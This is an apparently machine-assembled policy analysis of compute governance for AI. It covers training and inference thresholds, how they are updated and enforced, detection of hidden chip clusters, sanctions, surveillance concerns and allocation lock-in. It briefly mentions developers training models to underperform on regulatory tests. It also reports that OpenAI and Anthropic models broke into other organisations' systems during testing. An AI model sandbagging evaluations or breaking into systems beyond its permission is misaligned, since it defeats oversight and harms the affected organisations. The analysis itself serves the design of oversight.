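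Erben and colleagues favor raising the threshold as frontier models use more compute. They recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that the regulator can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also argue that models with a given capability may become less risky as people learn to defend against misuse, for example with the help of other AI models. This argument is plausible for spam or common computer attacks, which defenders can prepare for, but less convincing for biological weapons, because a model that could help someone build one would not become harmless when larger models appeared.

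### Buying capability at inference

A developer can also improve a model's answers by using more compute for each one. The model may write a long chain of reasoning, or produce many answers from which a program selects the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes four ways to stay under a training threshold, which Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, and using an unusually large amount of compute at inference. Only the last needs no additional training. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training may need only 10^24 if the developer compensates with more compute at inference.

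The hundredfold saving in training compute is illustrative rather than measured, and it requires the developer to use more compute on every answer. Suppose a developer saves 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP in training but has to use an extra 10^16 FLOP on each answer, about 17 times what the 1,000-token answer in the earlier example took. The extra compute would cancel out the saving after about 10 billion answers, which a service with 500 million users asking ten questions a day would reach in two days. Answering a million difficult questions would take only 10^22 extra FLOP, a tiny part of the saving. The loophole is therefore most attractive for narrow and valuable uses, including some dangerous ones, such as searching for flaws in software.

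### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these weaknesses. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that a threshold should be an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, and that regulators should not rely on it alone to decide which safety measures a model needs. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* agrees and adds that any threshold needs a way to be updated.

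Besides being available before training starts, a compute figure has practical advantages over testing what a model can do. Tests are expensive, and different testers can reach different conclusions because there is no standard method. A developer might also train a model to do badly on a test that would bring it under regulation. Staying below a compute threshold is less attractive, because training with less compute usually makes the model worse. A compute threshold also exempts most universities and small companies, since few of them can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

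Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, considers thresholds short-sighted. As Ansari summarises her argument, the relation between training compute and risk is unstable and does not always run in the same direction, and thresholds do not account for gains from how people use a model after training. A government that relied on thresholds would watch the largest models and miss smaller ones catching up. Ansari largely agrees, and calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier".

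That claim is fair if "determines" means that nothing else matters, but it doesn't show that compute is uninformative. Erben and colleagues point to a clear trend across 231 language models, in which those trained with more compute predicted text with less error. They concede that the link with capability has weakened as developers put more effort into later stages of training and into inference. A compute threshold may still be good enough as a filter if most of the dangerous general-purpose models are above it. Hooker's objection would be decisive if many of them were below it, but nobody has good evidence on how many are.

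The AI Act also lets the European Commission designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact even if its training compute was below 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would look for candidates among models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, which might indicate either a better method or a false report. For European law, this power to designate is a good reply to Hooker, although the Commission has to notice the model first.

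The definitions in the three American laws have no such route. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model in California, whatever it can do. California's law encourages developers to report critical safety incidents with smaller models but does not require it. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and that further legislation may then be needed. Hooker's criticism therefore applies much more strongly to these laws than to the European one.

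A badly chosen threshold does more harm in a ban than in a reporting requirement, so the treaty proposals that would ban large training runs need far better evidence for their thresholds.

### A cap on the rate of inference

Anthony Aguirre, who proposed the causal method of counting, would cap inference directly at 10^20 FLOP/s. A limit on the rate makes more sense than a limit on the total, because even a modest system would pass any fixed total if it ran long enough. How strict the cap is depends on which computations are counted together.

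Suppose the service with 500 million users runs a model with 300 billion active parameters, which takes about 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If every user gets ten answers of 1,000 tokens a day, the service produces about 58 million tokens per second and performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, a third of the cap. If the model also writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the rate rises tenfold to 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, more than three times the cap, even though the service generates an average of only about one token per second for each user.

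Suppose a single company runs 10,000 copies of the same model continuously on one project, such as finding flaws in other companies' software. At 100 tokens per second each, the copies perform 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 0.6% of the cap. A provider's total inference mostly reflects how many people use its service, so a limit on that total would stop the popular service but permit the project, even though the project concentrates far more work on one goal.

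OpenAI may already exceed the cap if all its inference counts as one system. If half of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents ran inference at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. To avoid shutting down such services, the authority could count only computations that work together, such as copies of a model that share a memory or exchange results. The cap would then be generous, allowing one project to run about 1.7 million copies of the model at 100 tokens per second. The authority would have to inspect how the copies communicate, because a developer could describe one large project as thousands of small ones.

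### Reports on heavy users

A milder measure would require providers to report any customer whose spending on inference passed a set level. Providers already bill their customers, so they would need few new records. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* leaves open whether inference thresholds could usefully supplement training thresholds.

The level of the threshold would be hard to choose. At $2 per chip-hour, $10 million a month pays for 5 million chip-hours, or about 6,900 H100s working continuously. The project with 10,000 copies would need about 1,500 chips at 40% utilisation and cost about $2.2 million a month, so the provider would not report it. A threshold of $2 million would catch the project, but also many ordinary companies with popular products. If prices halved, the project could double in size without spending more. A threshold in chip-hours would not be affected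 by changing prices, but faster chips would still let a project do more computation without reaching it.

A report on spending also can't show whether a customer serves a million people or works on one task. The provider could ask each customer above the threshold how many people use its product and how many copies of a model work together. Customers would report these figures themselves, but lying would be risky because the provider can see some of their traffic. Developers that run models on their own chips get no bill from a provider, so they would need a separate duty to report chip-hours.

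Identity checks are also harder for inference than for training. Ansari notes that a large training run has one identifiable customer and lasts for weeks, whereas inference consists of a huge number of small requests, many from other programs. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on privacy much more than monitoring a training run, because it would reveal what people ask.

### Ansari's ratings of inference measures

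*Beyond Training*, from September 2026, rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference on the same four-point scale as Ansari's earlier taxonomy of hardware mechanisms. Fifteen of the 20 rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially. These ratings look far better than those for the hardware mechanisms, where on-chip metering and hardware-enforced training licences still required research.

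To get the top rating, "currently deployable", a measure's underlying technology only has to be in commercial use, even if it would not give a government reliable information. Ansari therefore also asks who might try to defeat each measure: the model's developer, the company that runs it, a user, or someone who fine-tunes it. The measures work against users of low or medium ability if the company running the model cooperates. None is adequate if a capable state runs the model and wants to deceive the inspectors, for example by lying about which model is answering. Fine-tuning can remove restrictions that developers build into the model, but a provider's external controls may survive.

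The ratings mainly describe large commercial providers and do not separately cover models that people run on their own computers. They also depend on one author's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 measures, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two. This is reasonable agreement for such a small sample, but individual ratings remain uncertain.

The ratings suggest that, in a chain of compute authorities, a provider could soon help a domestic regulator monitor inference by the provider's customers. They give much less support to an international cap that states would have to verify in each other's data centres.

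### Ways to update a threshold

Legislators can change a reporting threshold by passing a new law, let a regulator change it, set a schedule for changing it, or give the decision to a panel of experts.

| Method | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | California, New York, Illinois | slow |
| Regulator's decision | EU delegated act | the regulator may not act, or may act under pressure |
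| Fixed schedule or formula | threshold one tenth of the largest known run | errors accumulate |
| Expert vote | panel in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | deadlock, and dispute over who sits on it |

Legislation gives a new threshold the most authority but takes the longest. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the state's legislature passed the bill in June 2025 and that the governor signed it in December, then signed an amended version in March 2026. The act takes effect in January 2027, about a year and a half after the legislature passed it. If efficiency doubles every nine months, methods would become about four times as efficient in that time.

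The three states have planned for regular advice on updating their laws. From 2027, California's Department of Technology is to advise on who the law should cover, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. From 2028, New York's new AI office, part of the Department of Financial Services, will recommend any changes to the law in yearly reports, and the Illinois bill provides for similar reports from 2029. The legislatures would still have to pass each change, and they are not obliged to.

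The European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers granted by the main law. Executive Order 14110 gave the US Secretary of Commerce a similar power. A regulator can act much faster than a legislature, but the AI Act's threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in Ansari's list of September 2026. A deadline for reviews may help. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a survey in which American agencies were more likely to review their rules if they had a clear interval between reviews. Erben and colleagues recommend two reviews a year.

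A schedule changes the threshold automatically. One version uses "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for more efficient methods, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. There is no agreed way to calculate it, and the error from a wrong rate grows each year. If a schedule halved the threshold every nine months but methods took twelve months to double in efficiency, the threshold would be half as high as intended after three years.

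Erben and colleagues suggest a formula that sets the threshold one order of magnitude below the largest known training run. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable without repeated votes. But companies often keep their training compute secret, so the regulator might use an estimate that was wrong by a factor of two or more. One company could also raise the threshold with a single enormous run, releasing its smaller competitors from their duties. Basing the threshold on the trend across many models would reduce this problem.

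Experts can consider facts that a formula leaves out, such as a new training method or a better defence against misuse, but they can also disagree for a long time about a number that determines which companies have to comply. A practical compromise would be to change the threshold on a set schedule unless the regulator, after hearing the experts, gives reasons for a different number. The threshold would then keep changing on schedule during a deadlock.

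## Enforcement when authority is delegated

A threshold or quota restrains only those who face consequences for exceeding it. When authority is delegated, the tier that notices a violation often did not make the rule, and it may lose money or influence by reporting the violation.

### Why a lower tier may under-report

A compute provider has a commercial reason to protect its largest customers. At $2 per chip-hour, a customer that rents 29,000 H100s all year pays about $510 million. If the provider reports that this customer has passed a limit, it may lose that income, and other customers may move to a more discreet competitor. The provider can protect the customer without lying, by accepting a doubtful description of a workload and passing it on.

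A state may protect its leading developer for tax revenue, prestige or military strength, especially if foreign rivals would carry on while the developer stopped. During China's national clean-air plan of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong similarly shielded their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed only when the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed them.

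Small omissions accumulate along the chain, just as mistakes in vouching do. If a developer, a provider and a state in turn each leave out a tenth of the compute they should report, the international body learns of only 73% of the total.

### Audits, double reports, liability and random visits

An independent auditor can compare a provider's reports with its bills, contracts and meters. The audit is less reliable if the provider chooses and pays the auditor, as companies usually do for their financial accounts. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy on all providers. Even then, an auditor who compares reported use with installed capacity can miss a run that is smaller than the measurement error.

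Under Aguirre's plan, companies would report to both the national and the international agency, so the two reports would expose a regulator that quietly reduced a company's figure. Double reporting would not catch a company that sent the same false number to both agencies, on its own or at its government's direction.

Holding each tier liable for violations by those below it gives a provider a reason to check its customers, but it can also give the provider a reason not to report what it finds. Suppose a provider pays a penalty of 100 if outsiders expose a customer's violation and 20 if it reports the violation itself. If outsiders have a 10% chance of finding out, the provider would pay 10 on average by staying silent, compared with 20 by reporting. The authority could make reporting less expensive than silence by reducing the penalty for self-reporting below 10 or raising the chance of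 exposure above 20%.

Random inspections raise that chance. Suppose a country has 200 data centres and inspectors visit 20 of them each year without warning. A developer that hides work at one site has a 10% chance of a visit, and one that spreads it over five sites has a 41% chance that inspectors visit at least one. If inspectors recognise only half of the violations at the sites they visit, the developer using one site has a 5% chance of being caught. Inspectors also need a right of entry that the state can't delay, because a few days' notice may be enough time to change what the chips are running.

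### The deterrence condition

A developer that cares only about expected gains and losses will obey a rule if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the authority detects and punishes a violation, F is the penalty, and G is what the developer gains by it. If a violation is worth €50 million and the penalty is €200 million, the chance has to be above 25%.

Under the AI Act, F has a legal maximum. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one above a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million. If its chance of punishment is 10%, that fine deters only violations worth less than €60 million, or 0.3% of turnover. Even if punishment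 were certain, the fine wouldn't deter a violation worth more than 3% of the company's turnover.

The fine is weakest against companies that grow fast. If a company's revenue triples within a year, 3% of last year's revenue is 1% of this year's. A start-up without revenue risks a fine of €15 million, roughly a tenth of what the 29,000-chip training run would cost.

The Commission can also fine a developer for withholding information or refusing access to a model. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu) covers incorrect, incomplete and misleading answers, with the same maximum fine as for other infringements. This gives honest companies a good reason to answer carefully. But a developer that already expects the maximum fine has little more to lose by lying, unless the Commission would punish the lie separately.

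Exclusion from the market could cost a company far more than a fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can restrict access to a model. A company that earns 20% of its revenue in the European Union would lose that share if it were excluded for a year, which is nearly seven times the maximum fine.

The condition fits companies better than states. Fines of any size may fail to deter a government that expects a decisive military advantage from a secret model, and a penalty imposed after a catastrophe comes too late. An authority therefore has to be able to stop the most dangerous training runs before they finish.

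### European enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the largest models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and impose fines. It can also have a model taken off the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered the security of advanced models, tests by outside experts, and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

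The AI Office took a particular interest in OpenAI and Anthropic because their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. According to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November it sent the two companies further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission had received incident reports but had learned of some incidents from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She also said that the companies sometimes seemed unaware of what their AI agents were doing (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*).

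Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation in October, but in November Virkkunen still described investigations as a possible later step. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined any provider under these powers.

Four months is a short time to judge a regulator by. The reported questions also concern safety and copyright rather than amounts of compute, so they don't test compute accounting. They do show how incomplete reports can be even when the law requires them, the companies are well known, and the regulator is asking.

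The Office's reach and resources are also in dispute. Constantin cites lawyers who argue that the Act exempts research and therefore does not cover testing. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, a Commission spokesman replies that the law applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The text of a compute licence would have to settle this point, because training takes place before there is a product to regulate. The same article puts the AI Office's staff at around 125. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* put the total at 140, with 40 people working on AI safety. The Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could raise the chance of detection more cheaply than hiring inspectors.

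### Which task fails first

Fines and inspections assume that the authority knows where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that an authority must control all capacity large enough to break an agreement, and divide enforcement into three tasks:

- Keep monitored facilities compliant, so that no known site runs prohibited work.
- Keep new chips inside the regime, so that every chip goes from the factory to a monitored site.
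- Find hidden capacity, meaning existing chips that nobody has declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten then look for each task's "enforcement breaking point", the amount of compute at which the available measures stop working. The breaking point matters because better training methods reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs. At monitored sites, inspectors can check each chip and cut the power as a last resort, so a lower threshold makes their work more expensive but not impossible. New chips come from a few factories that governments could monitor or, in the worst case, stop. Hidden sites become harder to recognise as they shrink, so Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden capacity will fail first.

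Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence is mostly about cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are conspicuous on a building of about 2,000 square metres. An automatic classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every one below. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container. Electricity records also become less useful as clusters get smaller, and an owner can avoid them by generating power on site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner who actively hides a site could conceal a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

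How serious this is depends on the cap. The table shows how long a hidden cluster running at 40% utilisation would take to reach three of the proposed caps.

| Hidden H100s | 10^24 FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | 10^25 FLOP (*Toward a Global Regime*) | 10^27 FLOP (Aguirre, *A Narrow Path*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 7.9 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
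| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

A cluster small enough to avoid detection by satellite would need years to exceed a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but a cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed a cap of 10^24 within a month and might go undetected. Higher caps will also become harder to enforce. If efficiency improves tenfold every 30 months, as estimated earlier, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would soon have to fall to 10^26, which 10,000 hidden H100s could reach in 290 days.

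### Weak points in the argument

Koopmanschap and Barten's confidence about known facilities depends on governments gathering the chips into monitored sites where inspectors have continuous access. Only one of the eight proposals they survey, the agreement by Scher and colleagues, requires this. Under the looser proposals, a developer could hide a prohibited run among its declared work, so enforcement could fail even at a known site.

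However, their estimate for hidden sites may be too pessimistic. The figure of 10,000 H100s comes from a single analysis of public images, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. If governments can track all new chips, the search for hidden chips also has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins. After that, the hidden stock can't grow and gradually becomes obsolete.

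The analysis leaves out consumer chips, such as those in phones and gaming computers, which is reasonable for today's largest models. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. The largest decentralised run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. But leaving out consumer chips becomes less safe as the necessary compute falls, which is the case the argument is about. If a dangerous model needed a hundredth as much compute, scaling in proportion, it would take 0.05 to 0.1% of those devices. That is still a great many phones, but a determined buyer would choose powerful graphics cards instead. Nobody would be tracking these from the factory, so control over new chips might fail along with the search for hidden ones.

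Koopmanschap and Barten also set aside legal, commercial and political friction, and concede that it may stop enforcement before the technical limits do. For new chips, their last resort is to halt production of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. This is technically simple because only three companies make it, but the governments concerned would have to close some of their most valuable factories. Similarly, aircraft can inspect a suspicious building more closely than satellites can, but only if the state below lets them fly. The ranking of the tasks is convincing as an account of what technology can detect, but it is little help in predicting which task governments would abandon first.

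### From a warning to cutting off chips

Detection deters nobody unless a penalty follows, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave that step unanalysed. A regulator could choose among sanctions of increasing severity:

| Sanction | Who bears the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning | the developer's reputation | no direct loss |
| Extra inspections | developer and regulator | slow, and needs staff |
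| Fine | the developer's owners | a rich company may treat it as a cost of business |
| No new chips or large training runs | the developer's future products | existing models keep running |
| Withdrawal of a model | the developer and the model's users | sudden disruption |
| Halting all the developer's chips | the developer and all its customers | the regulator may not dare |

*A Narrow Path* goes further still and would let national regulators dismiss teams, prosecute individuals, and dissolve a company and auction its assets.

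Severe sanctions have a credibility problem because the authority may not impose them. The p in the deterrence condition is the chance that the authority detects a violation multiplied by the chance that it then imposes the penalty. Suppose an authority would impose a €600 million fine in 80% of the cases it detects, but would withdraw a licence worth €5 billion in only 5% of them. A developer whose violation is detected then expects to lose €480 million from the threat of a fine and €250 million from the threat of withdrawal, so the smaller sanction deters more.

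A regulator may well be unwilling to withdraw a large provider's licence, because thousands of businesses, and perhaps hospitals and public offices, may have built their services on its models. They would notice the harm immediately, while the danger the rule was meant to prevent might never become visible. The regulator may be even less willing to act when the provider is foreign. An EU official told AFP, in the article The New Indian Express published, that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology.

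Governments do sometimes ban popular models. Alexander recounts that in 2026 the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears that people would use it for hacking and terrorism, then allowed its return once the company promised more safeguards. A temporary ban with a clear condition for lifting it was much easier to impose than a permanent revocation would have been.

A regulator is more likely to carry out a sanction that spares the developer's users. It could refuse the developer new chips, or suspend its permission for large training runs while existing services continue. If chips needed a regularly renewed licence, the regulator could easily halt their use, but deciding to do so would be no easier. If it issued separate licences for training and for inference, it could let only the training licences lapse. It would then have to check that the developer did not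 train on the chips still licensed for inference.

### Independent regulators in China

*A Narrow Path* expects national regulators to be adequately independent of political decision-making. This may not be realistic in China, where agencies answer to the government and the Communist Party, so a regulator would find it hard to close a laboratory that national leaders value. Local officials, whose careers depend on growth and investment, would do much of the daily work. Officials in a province with a successful AI company might delay inspections or help the company present its work favourably, much as officials in Hebei and Shandong did with their factories.

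The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear plants in China alongside two Chinese agencies, both within ministries that the Party leads. A treaty on AI compute could similarly rely on competent regulators and figures that outsiders can verify, without requiring the regulators to be politically independent. However, China already has nuclear weapons and would gain little by diverting material from a civil plant, whereas a hidden training run might give it a real advantage. The nuclear precedent is therefore better evidence that joint inspections can be administered than that they would work when a country has a strong motive to cheat.

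The motive to break an agreement may also change over time. While China depends on imported chips, losing them would be a heavy penalty. As its own factories improve, the penalty shrinks, and the deterrence condition may fail even if inspections are as good as before. The United States could also be tempted, since it already has the chips and would lose less than most countries by leaving.

### The surveillance objection

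Some critics of Plan A fear that controls on chips would lead to an "Orwellian dystopia". *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists this among the ten most common objections and answers that solving large problems often requires real sacrifices, and that these do not amount to authoritarianism.

Alexander replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that doctors can consult. Patients and doctors put up with paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most people never notice the system. Banks also check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American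 industries for burdensome regulation. His first estimate for the higher figure was 75. A chip expert he asked said 95, and Claude Fable gave 97.

The comparison works well for registering chips and inspecting large data centres, because few companies own them and an inspector who counts H100s learns nothing about private individuals. It works less well for a switch that lets a foreign government halt a country's data centres, because no medicine regulator has such a power. The banking example can also support either side, since Alexander himself describes bank monitoring as surveillance that people have come to accept.

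The authority's choice of what to record matters as much as its choice of whom to monitor. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) would limit on-chip monitoring to a few facts, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold, and exclude the training data. They expect companies to resist even this limited monitoring. In 2016 Apple fought an FBI demand for access to a suspected terrorist's iPhone, and the FBI paid a private firm to break into the phone before a court could decide whether Apple had to help. This left American law unclear on how far the government could force a company to open its devices.

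The objection gets stronger as the threshold falls. An authority looking for 10-megawatt sites can focus on a limited number of large buildings and industrial plants. An authority looking for 100 H100s, which draw about 100 kilowatts, would have to search the electricity records of millions of ordinary businesses in the United States alone, and would probably still miss a cluster running on its own generator.

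## The cost of changing an allocation, and lock-in

An authority that takes compute away from a violator, or finds that it gave a company too much, has to transfer the compute to somebody else. This can cost more than leaving the bad allocation in place. Lock-in occurs when an allocation or rule persists because replacing it with a better one would cost too much. No licensing scheme for compute has run long enough to show how serious lock-in would be. The best evidence comes from older schemes for radio frequencies and air pollution, but applying it to compute requires inference.

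### Five costs of moving compute

- Physical: chips sit in a particular building with its own power and cooling. A new user can often log in remotely, but shipping the chips to another site leaves them idle for weeks.
- Contractual: a provider may have promised the same chips to a customer for several years, and would have to compensate the customer or wait.
- Administrative: the new holder may need a security review, a licence and new reporting arrangements.
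- Legal: if a law fixes the shares or limits, legislators have to amend it.
- Political: holders who would lose compute can lobby, sue or, in an international body, block the change.

A buyer can usually pay the physical and contractual costs of changing an allocation. Political opposition is harder to overcome with money, because a government that blocks a change may want something else. Opposition also grows over time, as holders build on their allocations. The United States could drop the AI Diffusion rule easily, probably in part because no one yet held a quota worth defending.

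### When a move pays

Moving compute is worthwhile if

yearly gain × years remaining > cost of the move

The years remaining run from the day the chips restart until they wear out or the permission to use them ends.

Suppose a provider has 10,000 chips that each earn $2 an hour, or about $175 million a year in total. A new use would be worth 10% more, an extra $17.5 million a year, but switching would leave the chips idle for six weeks. The idle time would cost 10,000 × $2 × 1,008 hours, or about $20 million. The switch therefore pays only if the chips can then be used for at least another 14 months or so.

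When idle time is the only cost of switching, the number of chips and the price cancel out. The time needed to recover that cost is the idle time divided by the relative gain, here 6 weeks ÷ 0.1 = 60 weeks. If the switch took one day, it would take ten days. Lock-in should therefore be much weaker for compute that users can reach remotely than for chips that have to be shipped.

The condition adds up everyone's gains and losses, but the present holder cares only about its own. The holder will resist even a move with a large total gain if it has to give up the chips for nothing. A buyer can overcome this resistance by sharing the gain with the holder, provided the authority permits trade and trading costs are smaller than the gain.

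### What each further approval adds

In a chain of authority, a provider, a national regulator and an international body might all have to approve a transfer of chips. Suppose the chips have three years of useful life left when the transfer is proposed, the transfer itself takes six weeks, and approval at each tier adds four weeks during which the chips stand idle.

| Approvals | Weeks idle | Smallest gain that pays |
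|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 4.0% |
| one | 10 | 6.8% |
| two | 14 | 9.9% |
| three | 18 | 13.0% |

If changing an allocation required three approvals, compute would stay in its current use even when another use was worth 10% more, whereas a use worth 5% more would replace the current one if no approvals were required.

Most of this loss is avoidable. If the chips keep doing their old work while all three tiers decide, the smallest gain that justifies the change is only about 4.3%. An authority should therefore finish its reviews before anyone switches the chips off. That isn't possible when it has just withdrawn a violator's licence, because the violator's chips have to stop at once.

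The cost of applying is hardest on small holders. If each approval takes $500,000 of legal and security work, three approvals cost $1.5 million. A holder moving 10,000 chips to the better use would recover this in about one month, but a holder moving 100 chips would need more than eight years, which is longer than the chips are likely to be useful. Any tier may also refuse the application. If each tier approves 80% of applications, independently of the others, only 51% get through all three.

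### Easy correction or firm promises

An authority will make its first allocation with little experience, and some of its choices will be wrong. If it can change allocations with little disruption, it can correct these mistakes, and its threat to withdraw an allocation is more believable. A regulator that could move a provider's customers to a competitor within days would have much less reason to hesitate than one whose decision might shut down hospitals' software.

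But an issuer that can easily take compute away has power over every holder, even those who follow the rules. Sastry and colleagues warn that corporations and other powerful actors may try to use government control over compute for their own ends. They add that centralised power has historically helped to suppress dissent and entrench existing inequalities. A regulator under the influence of large companies could take compute from their rivals, so making allocations easy to change does not guarantee that they won't become entrenched.

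Uncertain permission also discourages investment. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and earns $30 million a year for five years. If its permission is secure, it earns $150 million in total. If there is a 25% chance at the end of each year that the issuer permanently withdraws permission, expected earnings fall to about $92 million (ignoring interest and any resale value), so it would not be worth building. Investors might instead put their money into chips outside the issuer's reach. Sastry and colleagues observe that American restrictions have given China stronger reasons to build a supply chain without American companies.

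Making allocations hard to change makes promises of compute believable, which matters most between states. A government that gave up its own chip programme for a share of compute under Plan A would want to know that nobody could cancel its share after an election or a quarrel. Without that assurance, it might not join.

This protection also keeps newcomers out. In the earlier example of a divided quota, State A and State B received 40 units each and the international body kept 20 in reserve. Once later members have used up the reserve, another country can get compute only if A or B gives some up, which neither has to do if each can veto changes.

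Growth can ease this conflict, so lock-in would be worst under the tightest caps. If the total supply doubles in a year, the authority can give a newcomer a 10% share by allocating it a fifth of the new chips, without taking any from existing holders. If a cap allows only 5% growth, the newcomer would have less than 5% of the total even if it received all the new chips.

### Television frequencies

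Radio spectrum resembles compute in some respects. One user's transmissions can exclude another's, and a licence is worth little without expensive equipment. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission has typically sold wireless companies 10- or 15-year licences that they could expect to renew. Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang (2017) argue in *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses* that these licences protect investment in networks but give their holders too much control over how the spectrum is later used. A holder can keep unused frequencies to block a competitor, or charge an innovator for access. When a new use needs many licences at once, a few holders can demand a very high price to cooperate.

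The FCC faced this last problem when it moved frequencies from television to other uses. A 2012 law let broadcasters sell their rights in a special auction and let the FCC assign different channels to those that did not sell, so a single station could no longer hold up the whole plan. Milgrom and colleagues say this greatly reduced the problem, though the reassignment still took much time, effort and money.

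A compute authority could similarly have the right to move a user to equivalent chips in another data centre. Suppose a developer needs 29,000 connected chips and 30 small customers are using parts of the site. Without that right, the last customer to agree to move could demand a large part of the project's value. Customers should be easier to move than television stations, because 1,000 H100s in one place are much like 1,000 in another, but only if their data may legally leave the site and they don't need a particular network.

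Very short licences have the opposite weakness. The FCC proposed three-year licences for one band of frequencies. A company could get two in a row at the first assignment, with no assurance of keeping the frequencies after six years. Industry groups complained that three years was too short to recover some investments. They had an obvious interest in longer terms, but the data centre in the example would have the same problem, since it costs $100 million and earns only $90 million in three years.

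Weyl and Zhang (2022), in *Depreciating Licenses*, find the same conflict in licences for fishing and mining, and conclude that no existing design is ideal for both investment and reallocation. The case for a trade-off is therefore strong, but its size is less clear because Milgrom and colleagues do not estimate the value lost through delay. The problem may also be smaller for compute than for broadcasting. AI chips become obsolete within years, while frequencies never wear out, so a poor allocation of existing chips partly corrects itself, unlike a poor allocation of permits, building sites or grid connections.

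### Free pollution permits

Emissions trading provides weaker evidence. Bornstein and Bedi report that the systems in the European Union, China, California and South Korea all give out allowances for free. The European system began in 2005, so existing polluters there have had this advantage for a long time.

The fear of carbon leakage may still be a good reason to give allowances away, so the long duration of the practice alone does not prove lock-in. To establish lock-in, a researcher would have to show that a government preferred another method but could not overcome the allowance holders' resistance. Bornstein and Bedi describe how the systems allocate allowances, but do not provide a history that would show this.

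If trading costs are low, giving early AI companies free compute permits could entrench their wealth without entrenching their use of chips. Fixed quotas that nobody can sell would entrench both.

### Rules that expire on the chip

The flexHEG, a proposed security processor for AI chips, would let governments choose how hard it is to change a rule. Its required updates appear to prevent lock-in, because every rule expires unless somebody renews it.

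The voting procedure can bring lock-in back. In the basic version that Aarne and Petrie describe, all approvers must sign a new rule, but a smaller number, such as a majority, can extend the old one. Suppose one of three approvers objects to lowering a cap of 10^25 FLOP. The other two can extend the old cap but cannot replace it. At the rate estimated earlier, methods would be about ten times as efficient after ten three-month extensions, so the unchanged cap would permit models that used to take 10^26 FLOP.

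Adding approvers makes abuse harder, but it makes rules harder to tighten too. Aarne and Petrie point out that the approver most willing to accept risk effectively sets the level of risk for everyone. A larger group is likely to include someone more tolerant of risk, and it takes longer to agree.

Deadlock would be more dangerous if no extension were possible. Aarne and Petrie consider an approver that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. That approver could refuse to sign, let everyone else's chips stop, and keep its own running.

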